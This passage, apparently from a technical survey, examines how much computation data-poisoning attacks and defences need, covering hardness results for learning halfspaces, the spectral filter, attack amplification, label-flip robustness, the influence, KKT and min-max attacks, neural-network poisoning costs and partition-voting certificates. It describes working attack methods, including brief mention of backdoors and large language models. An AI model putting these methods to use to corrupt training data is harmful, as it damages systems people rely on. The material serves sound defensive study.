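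"NP-hard" means a polynomial-time method for this problem would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found an efficient algorithm. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

Feldman and colleagues build the hard examples from networks:

1. They start with a network in which every point has five links. A cover is a set of points that touches every link. It is NP-hard to tell networks with a small cover from networks in which every cover is somewhat larger.
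2. They turn the network into linear equations with one unknown per point. If the network has a small cover, some solution satisfies a larger share of the equations than would otherwise be possible.
3. They multiply and combine the equations until the difference is extreme. Either some solution satisfies nearly all of them, or every solution fails on nearly all of them.
4. They replace each equation with two inequalities, one just below the required value and one just above it, and turn each inequality into a labelled example. A halfspace can always satisfy one inequality of a pair, but satisfying both requires an approximate solution to the equation.

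If the network has a small cover, some halfspace fits nearly all the examples; otherwise, no halfspace fits much more than half of them. A learner that could reliably find a halfspace fitting 51% of the examples in the first case would reveal which kind of network the examples came from.

The theorem shows that no efficient learner succeeds on every dataset, but it doesn't show that a poisoner can produce a dataset on which the learner fails. A poisoner could carry out steps 2 to 4 quickly if it had a hard network and knew a small cover for it, but the proof gives no way to generate such networks. NP-hardness concerns the worst network of each size, which may be rare and may take a lot of computation to find.

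A hardness result shows an advantage for the poisoner only if a polynomial-time poisoner can create the hard data. That includes the clean examples, because the maximum in the minimax formula runs over populations as well as poisonings. If the poisoner can create all of this data, a polynomial-time attack defeats every polynomial-time defence. Otherwise, both players may face problems that are too hard for them.

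The 2006 theorem also covers only learners that output a halfspace, and two later papers extended it. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) proved that finding a halfspace that fits 51% of the examples stays NP-hard even if a monomial fits 99% of them. A monomial is a much simpler rule that only checks whether a chosen set of conditions all hold. *Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds* (2017) showed that the problem remains NP-hard even if the learner can use a more flexible rule, which compares a polynomial in the features with a cutoff, as long as the polynomial's degree is fixed.

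It may not be possible to prove NP-hardness for learners that can output any rule. According to *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*, all known NP-hardness results require the learner's rule to resemble the true one, and there is evidence that this restriction is inherent.

### Data with a hidden key

A cryptographic argument avoids the restriction. Suppose each training input is an encrypted bit and its label is the bit itself. A learner that predicts the labels better than by guessing has then broken the cipher, whatever form its rule takes.

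In 2006, Feldman and colleagues applied this idea to a cipher whose decryption is a majority vote among many smaller majority votes. Each smaller vote is a halfspace, and at least one of them must agree with the decrypted bit slightly more than half the time. If that halfspace is the true rule, the encrypted data are examples of it with slightly fewer than half the labels wrong. Encryption is quick, so a poisoner can create these data in polynomial time and the result passes the check. But the poisoner needs a budget close to 50%, which few real poisoners have.

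*Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (Daniely, 2015) shows that learning can be hard with far fewer wrong labels. Even if the best halfspace's error is an arbitrarily small positive constant, no efficient learner can guarantee an error of ½ − 1/n^c, where n is the number of features and c is any constant. For 1,000 features and c = 2, that error is 49.9999%, barely better than guessing.

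Daniely assumes that random K-XOR formulas are hard to refute. A K-XOR formula is a list of constraints, each requiring the number of ones among K chosen variables to have a given parity, odd or even. If there are many constraints and they are random, no assignment of the variables satisfies much more than half of them. A refutation algorithm must certify this for most random formulas, but never for a formula that some assignment nearly satisfies.

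An efficient learner that succeeded would give an efficient refutation algorithm. If refutation is hard, every efficient learner must therefore fail on the data from some nearly satisfiable formula. But the hardness of refutation doesn't imply that a poisoner can find this formula. A poisoner can easily generate formulas with a planted solution, by picking the solution first and writing constraints to match. We need a separate, though plausible, assumption to conclude that every efficient learner fails on the data from these formulas.

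The work on lattice problems does pass the check. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and finding its shortest vectors in many dimensions seems to be hard even for quantum computers. If it is, no efficient learner can do noticeably better than guessing here either, although the best halfspace is almost always right. The hard inputs look like ordinary bell-shaped data in every direction except one, along which they lie in thin, evenly spaced layers. A learner who doesn't know that direction has no efficient way to find the layers, but someone who knows it can generate the inputs quickly by drawing a position in the layers and adding random noise in all other directions.

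Cryptographic hardness also limits defences against a weaker poisoner. Under Massart noise, the poisoner only chooses the probability, at most η, that each input's label is flipped at random. A polynomial-time learner can guarantee an error at most slightly above η. Suppose η is 10% and the poisoner uses this probability on only 1% of inputs, leaving the other labels clean. The best halfspace then has an error of 0.1%, but the efficient learner's guarantee is still about 10%.

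*Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, by Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, shows that no efficient learner can improve this guarantee by more than a constant factor, even when the best halfspace is almost perfect. The proof assumes that recovering secret numbers from slightly inaccurate linear equations is hard. Whoever picks the secret can write such equations quickly, so this result also passes the check. The damage is limited, though, because the efficient learner still keeps its error near η.

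### Small budgets and familiar inputs

Efficient learners can do much better if the budget is very small. Blanc and colleagues describe a method from Kearns and Li that works under malicious noise. Suppose an efficient algorithm needs m clean examples. The learner runs it on many separate samples of m examples and tests each resulting rule on further data. If the budget is η, a sample is entirely clean with probability (1 − η)^m, which is about 1/m when η = (ln m)/m. For m = 1,000, this budget is 0.7% and about one sample in 1,000 is clean, so the learner can feasibly draw enough samples to get one. With a budget of 10%, only about one sample in 10^46 is clean.

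Knowing the input distribution also helps, because the hard examples above depend on very unusual inputs. If the inputs are bell-shaped in every direction, polynomial-time algorithms can keep the error of a halfspace within a constant multiple of η under malicious noise.

Matching the best halfspace almost exactly still takes a lot of computing time. *Embedding Hard Learning Problems into Gaussian Space* (Klivans and Kothari, 2014) shows that a learner whose error must be within ε of the best halfspace's error on Gaussian (bell-shaped) inputs needs time at least n raised to a power of order log(1/ε), where n is the number of features. This power grows as ε shrinks, so no single polynomial in n bounds the running time for every ε. The proof assumes that sparse parities are hard to learn from noisy examples. A sparse parity labels an input by whether the number of ones among a few hidden features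 is odd or even. A poisoner who picks the hidden features can generate examples with little computing time.

### The spectral filter

Knowledge of the inputs also makes it possible to estimate a mean efficiently. Diakonikolas and colleagues showed in 2016 how to do this in polynomial time with an error that doesn't grow with the number of features. The error of earlier efficient methods did grow, because poison can be hard to detect in many dimensions.

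Suppose the clean data have 10,000 independent, bell-shaped features, each with a standard deviation of 1. A typical clean point is then about √10,000 = 100 from the centre. A poisoner with a budget of 1% puts all its points at a distance of 100 in one direction. A sphere filter keeps them because they are no farther out than typical clean points, and the mean moves by 1% of 100, which is 1.

Taking the median of each feature separately doesn't solve the problem. The poisoner can add points that are high in every feature, which moves each median from the 50th to about the 50.5th percentile of the clean values, a shift of only 0.013 standard deviations. But with d features, the shifts combine to a distance of 0.013 × √d, by the Pythagorean theorem.

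The table compares these errors with that of the spectral filter for 1% poison. The filter's figures leave out a constant factor.

| Number of features | Mean after a sphere filter | Median of each feature | Spectral filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.13 | About 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1.3 | About 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 13 | About 0.02 |

The spectral filter uses the fact that poison cannot move the mean much without also raising the variance. If the poisoned points lie at distance a in some direction, they move the mean by ηa and raise the variance in that direction by about ηa². In the example with 10,000 features, the mean moves by only 1, but the variance rises from 1 to about 100. If the clean features are independent with a variance of 1, the filter works as follows:

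1. Compute the mean of the data and the covariance matrix, which gives the variance in every direction.
2. Find the direction with the largest variance. This is the matrix's leading eigenvector, and standard software can find it quickly.
3. If the variance in this direction is close to 1, stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise, project every point onto the direction and look for a distance beyond which there are many more points than a bell curve would produce.
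5. Remove the points beyond that distance and go back to step 1.

In the example, most clean points are within 3 units of the true centre along the chosen direction, while the poison is at 100, so one round removes all of the poison. A poisoner can spread its points over many directions, but each round then removes some of those points. The removed points are mostly poison, so the filter removes few clean points before it stops.

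The stopping rule limits the remaining damage. If the poison adds at most λ to the variance in any direction, then ηa² is at most λ, and the shift ηa is at most √(ηλ). A poisoner who can replace examples can hide added variance of order η ln(1/η), so the filter has to tolerate a λ of that size. For example, the most extreme 1% of clean points in any direction account for about 8% of the variance there, and the poisoner can replace them with poison that contributes the same amount, leaving the total unchanged. With this λ, the error is of order η√(ln(1/η)), which gives the 0.02 in the table for a budget of 1%.

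Diakonikolas and colleagues also give a slower version that weights the points instead of deleting them. Both versions extend to bell-shaped data whose variances and correlations are unknown. The learner then estimates the whole distribution, and the probability it gives to any event is wrong by at most order η(ln(1/η))^(3/2). This requires on the order of d²/η² examples. For 100 features and a budget of 1%, that is 100 million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

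### The statistical-query barrier

With unlimited time, a learner could reduce the error in its estimate of the mean to order η, without the factor √(ln(1/η)). Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart studied in 2017 whether an efficient learner can do the same. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) summarises their result as showing that efficient statistical-query algorithms cannot reach the best accuracy that the data permit.

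A statistical-query learner has access to averages over the population but not to individual examples. It submits a function that takes one example and returns a number between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average, with an error of up to τ. For instance, a query could estimate the share of all emails that are spam and mention a bank. A learner with n examples can estimate such an average to within about 1/√n, so τ represents the amount of data and the number of queries represents the running time. Most common methods fit this model, including gradient descent and the spectral filter.

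The barrier holds when the poisoner can both add and remove points, as under nasty noise. It doesn't hold in Huber's model, where the poisoner can only add points. In that model, a polynomial-time algorithm published in 2018 by the inventors of the spectral filter estimates the mean with an error of order η. Deletion makes the problem harder because removing extreme clean points lowers the variance, so the poisoner can add more poison before the variance looks abnormal.

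In the hard case, the centre of the population is shifted slightly in a secret direction. The poisoner changes the data along this direction so that their average, variance and several higher moments match those of an unshifted bell curve. A query then gets nearly the same answer as it would on unshifted data, unless it probes close to the secret direction. High-dimensional space has exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions, so trying them all takes too long. The poisoner already knows the secret direction and only has to adjust each point along it, which takes polynomial time.

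The barrier has little effect on the learner in practice, since √(ln(1/η)) is about 2.1 for a budget of 1% and 3.0 for 0.01%. It also doesn't apply to every algorithm. From clean examples, Gaussian elimination can learn which features determine a parity in polynomial time, although no efficient statistical-query learner can. But Gaussian elimination solves a system of equations exactly, so even a few wrong labels can make it fail.

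### Does it help the poisoner to choose which examples to corrupt?

Under nasty noise, the poisoner can choose which examples to corrupt. If the learner has unlimited time, this freedom at most about doubles the error the poisoner can force. Blanc and colleagues find that its effect on efficient learners depends on whether the learner must handle every population or only one it knows.

#### When the learner must handle every population

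In this case the two models are nearly equivalent. If an efficient learner has an error of at most ε under malicious noise at rate η, another efficient learner has an error of at most about ε(1 − η) + η under nasty noise at the same rate.

Removing examples has the same effect as changing the population. If a nasty poisoner deletes every bank email, the remaining examples look like a clean sample from a population without bank emails, and the learner's guarantee also holds for that population. The remaining part is at least 1 − η of the original population and adds at most ε(1 − η) to the error. The learner may get everything in the deleted part wrong, which adds at most η. If ε equals the malicious-noise limit of η/(1 − η), the total is 2η, which is the limit under nasty noise for a learner with fixed labels.

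A nasty poisoner also sees the whole sample before acting. Blanc and colleagues deal with this using an earlier result by Blanc and Valiant, which shows that a larger sample can remove this advantage. They also need a new way to make the learner reliable, because the usual method can fail under nasty noise. That method trains several models on separate parts of the data and keeps the one that does best on a part set aside, but the poisoner can coordinate its corruptions across all the parts. Their learner instead shuffles the data, trains a model on each part, and outputs a randomised rule whose error is the average of the models' errors.

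#### When the learner knows the population

If the learner only has to handle one known distribution of inputs, the poisoner's ability to remove examples can matter much more. Blanc and colleagues assume, as most of cryptography does, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Under this assumption, they show that for any factor r, there is a class of rules that an efficient learner can learn under malicious noise at some rate η, but no efficient learner can learn under nasty noise at rate η/r.

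In the construction, each rule has a secret codeword, a long string of +1s and −1s with very few −1s. The inputs are divided into a key side and a value side. The key side consists of blocks, and every input in a block is labelled with the same symbol of the codeword, so clean data repeat the codeword many times. On the value side, a pseudorandom function generates the labels using a key derived from the codeword. Without the key, no efficient learner can tell these labels from coin tosses.

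A malicious poisoner can add wrong labels to a block, but it cannot remove most of the correct ones. If a block contains many examples of each label, the learner treats the block's symbol as unknown. The codeword comes from an error-correcting code, so the known symbols narrow it down to a short list of candidates. The learner then tests these candidates on the value side.

A nasty poisoner can change every −1 on the key side to +1. This takes few corruptions because there are few −1s. The key side then looks the same for every codeword, so the learner cannot recover the key and can only guess on the value side.

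The poisoner goes through the data once, changing some labels, and doesn't need to know the codeword. A learner with unlimited time could keep its error to about 2η by best-fit search. If one-way functions exist, no efficient learner can get close to that error, so some attacks take much less computation than any adequate defence.

The printed construction gives a large gap only at very small budgets. At a nasty-noise rate just under 0.4%, the tolerable malicious-noise rate is about 1.8%, or 4.6 times as high. For a ratio of ten, the nasty-noise rate must fall to about 0.00026%. The paper also states that no efficient learner reaches 51% accuracy under nasty noise, but its constants don't support this figure. With those constants, about half of all inputs fall on the key side, where a learner that always answers +1 is almost always right. By guessing on the value side, the same learner reaches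 about 75% accuracy overall. A smaller key side would bring this down to 51%, but the same ratio would then require even smaller budgets.

#### Learners that ignore contradictions

The successful learner in this construction uses contradictory labels as evidence of an attack. Many other learners are unaffected when the same input appears once with each label. This is true of any learner that uses only correlations between the label and functions of the input, because the two examples' contributions to each correlation cancel.

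For learners of this kind, the tolerable noise rates under the two models differ by at most a factor of two. If such a learner is efficient and tolerates malicious noise at rate η on a known distribution, then some efficient learner tolerates nasty noise at rate cη, for any constant c < 1/2. A nasty poisoner replaces an example with one corruption, and a malicious poisoner can achieve the same effect with two, by adding a copy of the clean example with a contradictory label to cancel it and then adding the new example.

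Blanc and colleagues show that the factor of two cannot be improved if one-way functions exist. Their proof uses another construction with a key side, where the nasty poisoner turns half of the key-side examples into contradictions of the other half. This attack also takes polynomial time. They describe the class of rules behind the larger gap as artificial, and leave open whether ignoring contradictions is a disadvantage for any natural class.

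## How much computation does the poisoner need?

The cryptographic constructions show that a poisoner can sometimes work quickly, but they use specially built rules or unusual inputs. Against an ordinary learner, harmful poison might exist and still take centuries to find. The search time would then protect the learner, just as the time needed to find the key protects a cipher.

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody proved that deterministic learners which already fail occasionally cannot rely on this kind of protection, at least if a feasible attack means one that runs in polynomial time.

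### From occasional failure to near-certain failure

The poisoner first picks a bad event that it can test for on a finished model. The event could be that the model labels one particular phishing email as legitimate, or that its test error exceeds 5%. The clean training sample is random, so this event has some probability μ even without an attack. The theorem states that a polynomial-time poisoner can raise the probability from μ to any chosen ρ below 1 by replacing, on average, at most

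(2/μ) × √(m × ln(2/(1 − ρ)))

of the m training examples. The table gives this bound for a million examples and a target of ρ = 99%.

| Probability of failure without attack | Examples replaced, at most | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9,200 | 0.9% |
| 10% | 46,000 | 4.6% |
| 1% | 460,000 | 46% |

The square root of a million is 1,000, so the number of changes is of order 1,000 if we ignore the factors that depend on μ and ρ. With 100 times as much data, the fraction the poisoner needs to change is only a tenth as large.

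Every replacement has the correct label, so checking the labels would not reveal the poisoning. The poisoner also works online, meaning it decides about each example knowing only that example and the earlier ones.

Earlier attacks either ran in polynomial time or needed few changes to the data, but not both. The polynomial-time attacks needed a constant share of the data, because controlling a share p raised the probability of failure by only about p. The others needed only about √m changes, but their proofs showed only that suitable changes exist, as Talagrand's inequality does in the coin game.

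### The coin-tossing argument

The proof adapts an attack on collective coin tossing, where each of n people sends one message and a fixed rule turns all the messages into heads or tails. Kalai, Komargodski and Raz showed that an attacker who corrupts about √n of the people can nearly determine the result. In the poisoning version, each training example is a message, and heads means the bad event happens.

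The poisoner keeps track of c, the probability of the bad event given the examples fixed so far, if the remaining ones are drawn at random. At the start c equals μ. After the last example it is either 0 or 1, because the learner is deterministic. When a new example arrives, the poisoner compares its effect on c with a small threshold τ:

1. If some correctly labelled example would raise c by at least τ, the poisoner uses the one that raises it most.
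2. If no example would do so, but the one that arrived would lower c by at least τ, the poisoner replaces it with the best one available. At least one example does not lower c, because c is the average over all possible next examples.
3. Otherwise, the poisoner keeps the example that arrived.

Each replacement raises c by at least τ on average, compared with leaving the data alone. Since c can rise by only 1 − μ in total, the average number of replacements is at most (1 − μ)/τ.

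The examples the poisoner keeps each change c by less than τ, and on average they do not lower it. The attack fails only if these small changes add up to a fall of at least μ. Random steps of size τ typically add up to about τ√m over m examples, so a fall that large is very unlikely when τ is well below μ/√m. For a million examples, μ = 50% and a target of 99%, a threshold τ of about 1/6,000 is enough, and a poisoner that knows c exactly replaces about 3,000 examples on average. The theorem's figure of 9,200 is higher and allows for errors in estimating c.

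### Polynomial does not mean cheap

The poisoner can estimate c by completing the dataset at random many times, running the learner on each version and counting the failures. To estimate a probability near one half with a standard error of 1/6,000, it needs about 9 million runs. It must do this at least once for each of the million examples, which takes about 9 × 10^12 runs in total. At a thousandth of a second per run, the attack would take nearly 300 years. The proof requires even more precise estimates, because small errors add up over a million steps.

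The poisoner needs this much computation because it treats the learner as a black box. A poisoner that knows how the learner works may need far less. For example, if the learner predicts the more common side of a coin, the poisoner can change heads to tails without any test runs.

The theorem also doesn't cover a learner that almost never fails, which is why it does not contradict the guarantee for the spectral filter. For a million examples and a target of 99%, the bound exceeds the whole dataset once μ is below about 0.5%. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody give a failure probability of 1/1,000 as an example of a weakness that an attack can amplify, but at that level the bound exceeds the dataset unless there are more than about 21 million examples.

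The result also doesn't cover a learner with hidden randomness, like the one that drew its tosses in secret in the coin game. The bound on replacements is an average, so a single attack may need more. The poisoner must also be able to draw fresh examples and label them correctly.

### The smallest attack can be hard to find

To avoid notice, a poisoner wants to change as little of the training data as possible. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) studies how many training labels the poisoner must flip to change a linear classifier's prediction on one chosen input. It assumes the poisoner knows the learner uses a linear classifier, but not which loss function or training method. It defines the robustness r as the smallest number of flips after which some linear classifier fits every training label and also gives the chosen input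 the label the poisoner wants.

Their main theorem is that deciding whether r is below a given number is NP-complete. This means that the problem is NP-hard, but that anyone can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The proof starts from the problem of finding a small cover in a network, a set of nodes that touches every link. It gives each node its own feature, adds one extra feature, and builds the following data:

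- Each node becomes a negative training example that has only the node's feature.
- Each link becomes a positive training example that has the features of its two nodes and the extra feature.
- The chosen test input has only the extra feature, and the poisoner wants the classifier to label it negative.

Suppose the classifier adds the weights of the features present and outputs "positive" if the total is at least zero. The extra feature needs a negative weight, or the test input would be classified as positive. A link's example can stay positive only if at least one of its two nodes has a positive weight. But a positive weight also makes that node's own example positive, so the poisoner must flip that example's label. If the poisoner flips only node labels, the nodes whose labels it flips therefore form a cover. Flipping a link's label doesn't reduce the number of flips, because flipping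 the label of one of its nodes would work as well.

Any cover also gives an attack. The poisoner flips the labels of the nodes in the cover, and a classifier with weight 3 on those nodes and −1 on everything else fits the new data. The total for each link is then at least 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. In a triangle, the smallest cover has two nodes, so the smallest attack flips two labels.

The printed proof does not account for the constant that a linear classifier can add to the total. With a weight of 1 on every feature and a constant of −2, the total is −1 for each node, 1 for each link and −1 for the test input. The poisoner then gets the label it wants for any network without flipping anything. The proof therefore works only for classifiers without a constant.

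The theorem is still true, for a simpler reason. Suppose the test input has a feature that no training example has. A classifier can use the weight of this feature to give the test input either label without changing its predictions on the training data. The robustness r is then the smallest number of training labels that any linear classifier gets wrong, so finding r is the same problem as finding the linear classifier that best fits the training data. The 2006 theorem of Feldman and colleagues implies that even approximating r is NP-hard. Even when flipping 1% of the labels is enough, no efficient method can always find an attack that flips fewer than 49%, unless P = NP.

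### Bounds on real datasets

A problem that is hard in the worst case may be easier on ordinary datasets. Gupta and colleagues compute lower and upper bounds on r instead of its exact value.

The upper bound comes from adding many copies of the test input with the desired label and training an ordinary linear classifier. If the classifier gives the test input that label, the training labels it gets wrong are a set of flips that satisfies the definition. The lower bound comes from splitting the training data into small parts, finding the exact minimum number of flips for each part, and adding up the results. An attack on the whole dataset must also work on every part, so it cannot use fewer flips than this sum.

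On 15 datasets, computing the upper bound took less than two minutes per test input, and computing the lower bound took less than four. The table gives averages for five of the datasets. The last column shows the share of test inputs that got the desired label after a learner trained on data with the flips from the upper bound.

| Dataset | Training examples | Lower bound | Upper bound | Success of the flips |
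|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0 or 4 | 1,404 | 0.03 | 11 | 17% |
| Loan applications | 11,200 | 111 | 3,548 | 93% |
| Emo (text) | 11,678 | 560 | 2,153 | 97% |
| Tweets | 18,000 | 8 | 4,256 | 100% |
| Census income | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 | 33% |

The two bounds are usually far apart, and the average lower bound was below one flip on 11 of the 15 datasets. Individual inputs can have much higher lower bounds than the average. On the census data, the median lower bound was zero, but 5% of the test inputs had lower bounds above 500.

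Neither bound applies directly to a particular learner, because r requires a classifier that fits every label perfectly. Suppose 100 training emails have identical features, with 51 labelled spam and 49 labelled legitimate, and the test email is almost the same. Flipping two spam labels makes "legitimate" the majority label, and an ordinary learner would probably then classify the test email as legitimate. But r is at least 49, because no classifier can fit all 100 emails until they have the same label.

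The loan data suggest that this matters in practice. IP-RELABEL, an older method that uses knowledge of the learner's loss function, found attacks for 60% of the test inputs, using 42 flips on average. The lower bound averaged 111 over all the inputs. The two averages cover different inputs, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a learner should not treat the lower bound as a certificate.

The definition can also make an attack look easier than it is. After the flips, several classifiers may fit the data perfectly, and the learner may choose one that still gives the test input its old label. This may partly explain why the flips on the digit data succeeded only 17% of the time.

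### Proving an attack and proving its absence

A poisoner who has found an attack can prove it by handing over the poisoned dataset. Anyone can then train the learner on it and check the prediction. Computer scientists call such a short, checkable proof a witness.

A certificate has to rule out every attack within the budget. With 1,404 digit images, there are about 8 × 10^24 ways to choose ten labels to flip. That is too many to retrain the learner on each version, so the certificate needs a mathematical argument that covers them all at once. For the robustness r, such an argument probably does not always exist in a short form. If it did, every problem in NP would have short proofs for the answer "no" as well as for "yes", which most complexity theorists doubt.

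This asymmetry is about the length of proofs and does not make attacks quick to find. An algorithm that always decided whether an attack exists would help the poisoner and the learner equally. In practice, the poisoner has the advantage of needing only one attack that works, even if it is not the smallest. The learner also has an advantage because it can choose a training procedure that makes certificates easy to obtain, such as a vote among models trained on separate blocks of data.

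### Shortcuts through the bilevel problem

An indiscriminate poisoner's bilevel problem is hard to solve exactly, even for logistic regression. But most poisoners would settle for an attack that does a lot of damage, and researchers have found several ways to simplify the search for one.

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) presents three attacks on linear classifiers. The poisoner knew the test set and could add points equal to 3% of the clean data, a budget of 2.9% of the combined data. The learner used one of five filters, each set to remove 5% of every class. Koh et al. judged each attack by the damage it did against the filter that worked best.

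Their first simplification reduces the number of unknowns. For a support vector machine or logistic regression with two classes, they prove that copies of two distinct poisoned points, one per class, can produce any model that a larger variety of points could. The proof assumes that the feasible set is fixed and convex, and allows fractional numbers of copies. On the Enron emails, the poisoner has to choose two points instead of 124. The copies also help the poison pass filters that look for isolated points, because every poisoned point has close neighbours.

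The three attacks then deal with the nested training problem in different ways.

#### The influence attack

The influence attack moves the poisoned points in small steps that raise the test loss, as Biggio and colleagues did with their single image. Apart from a constant factor, the effect of moving a poisoned point x is

change in test loss = −g × H⁻¹ × J

J describes how moving x changes the gradient it contributes to training. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and its inverse converts that change in gradient into a change in the model's parameters. The parameters change little in directions where doing so would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the data. g gives the effect of the parameter change on the test loss. After each step, the attack moves the points back into the feasible set and retrains the model.

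Adding 3% of poison to the Enron data raised the test error from 3% to 21%, and even 1% of poison raised it to 13%. On the Dogfish photographs, 3% of poison raised the error from 1% to 8%, but it had little effect on the digits 1 and 7. The attack was too slow for the IMDB reviews, which have 89,527 features, so H has about 8 billion entries. The attack avoids writing out the whole matrix, but each step still takes a lot of computation.

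#### The KKT attack

In the KKT attack, the poisoner first picks decoy parameters, which describe a model that has a high test error but still fits the training data fairly well. It then looks for poison that makes training end at this model. For a convex loss, this happens when the loss gradients from the clean and poisoned points cancel at the decoy, which the poisoner can check without retraining. The attack is named after the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which describe the solution of an optimisation problem. The poisoner no longer has to solve the nested problem, but the choice of decoy limits how well the attack can work.

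#### The min-max attack

Steinhardt and colleagues computed M with an algorithm whose poison can have a high loss without doing much harm on clean data. The min-max attack improves this algorithm by also requiring the poison to have a low loss under the decoy parameters, which have a high test error. The learner can then fit the poison by moving towards the decoy parameters.

With these faster methods, Koh and colleagues could also attack the IMDB reviews, where 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 29%. Their best attack on the Enron emails raised the error from 3% to 24%.

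All three methods can miss better attacks. With 30% added poison on the digits 1 and 7, the influence attack raised the error by 7.5 points, while Steinhardt and colleagues' specialised method raised it by 39. Koh and colleagues suggest that poor settings or the limits of gradient steps may explain the difference. A filter that withstands a gradient attack may therefore still have a serious weakness.

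### The cost of poisoning a neural network

These shortcuts work less well on neural networks. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the condition behind the KKT attack no longer identifies a single trained model. Many older methods also place the poisoned points one by one, which takes longer as the budget grows.

*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* introduced a faster method in 2022, total gradient descent ascent. A second neural network takes clean images with their labels and turns them all into poison in one pass. The poisoner adjusts this network rather than each image, so the running time does not grow with the budget. Each adjustment accounts for how the learner's parameters would change in response, using the same kind of calculation as the influence attack. The learner's model then trains for 20 steps before the next adjustment, which takes much less computation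 than retraining it fully.

The table compares attacks on the full set of MNIST digits, with poison equal to 3% of the clean training data. Each entry gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points and the hours of computation. A negative loss means accuracy rose.

| Attack | Logistic regression | Three-layer network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flips | 1.52 (0 h) | 0.05 (0 h) | 0.01 (0 h) |
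| Original min-max | 2.55 (0.7 h) | −0.03 (13 h) | −0.42 (63 h) |
| Improved min-max | 2.79 (19 h) | 0.22 (73 h) | 0.06 (246 h) |
| Back-gradient | 2.53 (27 h) | 0.37 (239 h) | 0.09 (2,153 h) |
| Total gradient | 2.79 (1.1 h) | 1.50 (15 h) | 1.11 (75 h) |

The back-gradient attack, which traces the effect of the poison back through a limited number of training steps, ran for about 90 days on the convolutional network and lowered its accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. The total-gradient attack took about three days and lowered accuracy by 1.11 points, 12 times as much, but this was still only 111 of the 10,000 test images. Simple label flips needed no search and did more than half as much damage to logistic regression as the best attack.

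The total-gradient attack did more harm on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. It lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18, a much deeper network, from 94.95% to 89.41%. The attack took 162 hours on eight graphics processors in parallel. According to the paper, attacks on such deep networks, and on larger datasets such as ImageNet, still require a lot of computation.

Larger budgets helped only modestly, and at high budgets the loss of accuracy was much smaller than the amount of poison. Two older attacks on the digits 1 and 7 became less effective when the paper repeated them with more training data and the same 3% of poison. Success on 1,000 images, a common size in early experiments, is therefore poor evidence that an attack will work on a full dataset.

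A poisoner that does not know the learner's model may do worse still. Poison designed against logistic regression lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by only 0.27 points. But poison designed against the convolutional network lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 3.22 points, more than the 2.79 points from poison designed against logistic regression itself. The attack on logistic regression had therefore missed a more harmful set of poison, even for a simple linear model.

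For the same reason, the small accuracy losses on neural networks do not establish that these networks are safe. They are lower bounds on the possible damage, obtained with the methods and hardware of 2022, and the total-gradient attack had just shown that earlier methods greatly underestimated that damage. The experiments also measure only overall accuracy. A targeted or backdoor attack can succeed while leaving overall accuracy almost unchanged, so the computation it requires needs to be measured separately, including for large language models.

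## When can the defender compute protection cheaply?

The spectral filter protects the learner with little computation when the clean data have a known shape. Several other methods work without that assumption, and some produce a certificate in less time than a poisoner would need to search for a good attack.

### Splitting the data and voting

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) turned the idea of blocks and voting into a practical defence for neural networks. As in the method of Gao and colleagues, the learner trains one model on each of k parts of the data, and the label with the most votes wins. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns data into a number, assigns each example to a part. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and use the remainder after dividing by k. Inserting or deleting one example therefore changes at most one vote. Training must also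 be deterministic, or a model could change its vote by chance, so they sort the examples within each part and fix the random seeds.

Suppose 210 models vote on an email, with 150 votes for "spam" and 60 for "legitimate". An inserted example can move at most one vote from "spam" to "legitimate", which narrows the gap of 90 by two. After 44 insertions the vote is at worst 106 to 104, so the result cannot change. A 45th insertion could produce a tie at 105 votes each, and the tie-breaking rule would then decide. In general, the number of insertions and deletions that cannot change the result is

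⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2⌋

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down.

The defender can do this calculation without searching over attacks. It accounts for a poisoner who knows the hash function and sends each poisoned example to a different part. Replacing an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the old and new versions may belong to different parts. A certificate of 44 therefore covers 22 replacements.

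The certificate also covers backdoors, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out. If the learner certifies an email that contains the trigger, the email gets the same label it would get without poison in the training data. This helps only if the trigger does not fool models trained on clean data.

### What voting costs

Each example goes to only one model, so training all k models takes about as long as training one model on all the data, apart from a fixed start-up time for each model. Prediction takes more memory and compute because the learner has to store k models and run all of them on every input. The largest drawback is usually lower accuracy, since each model is trained on so little data.

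The table gives Levine and Feizi's results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs. The training time is the time to train one model on a single graphics processor, multiplied by the number of models. The last column gives the number of insertions and deletions at which the learner still classifies half the test images correctly with a certificate.

| Dataset | Models | Training time | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified changes |
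|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 6.6 h | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 13.5 h | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1.2 h | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 2.4 h | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 5.0 h | 23% | 45% | None |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 2.2 h | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 2.7 h | 36% | 56% | 4 |

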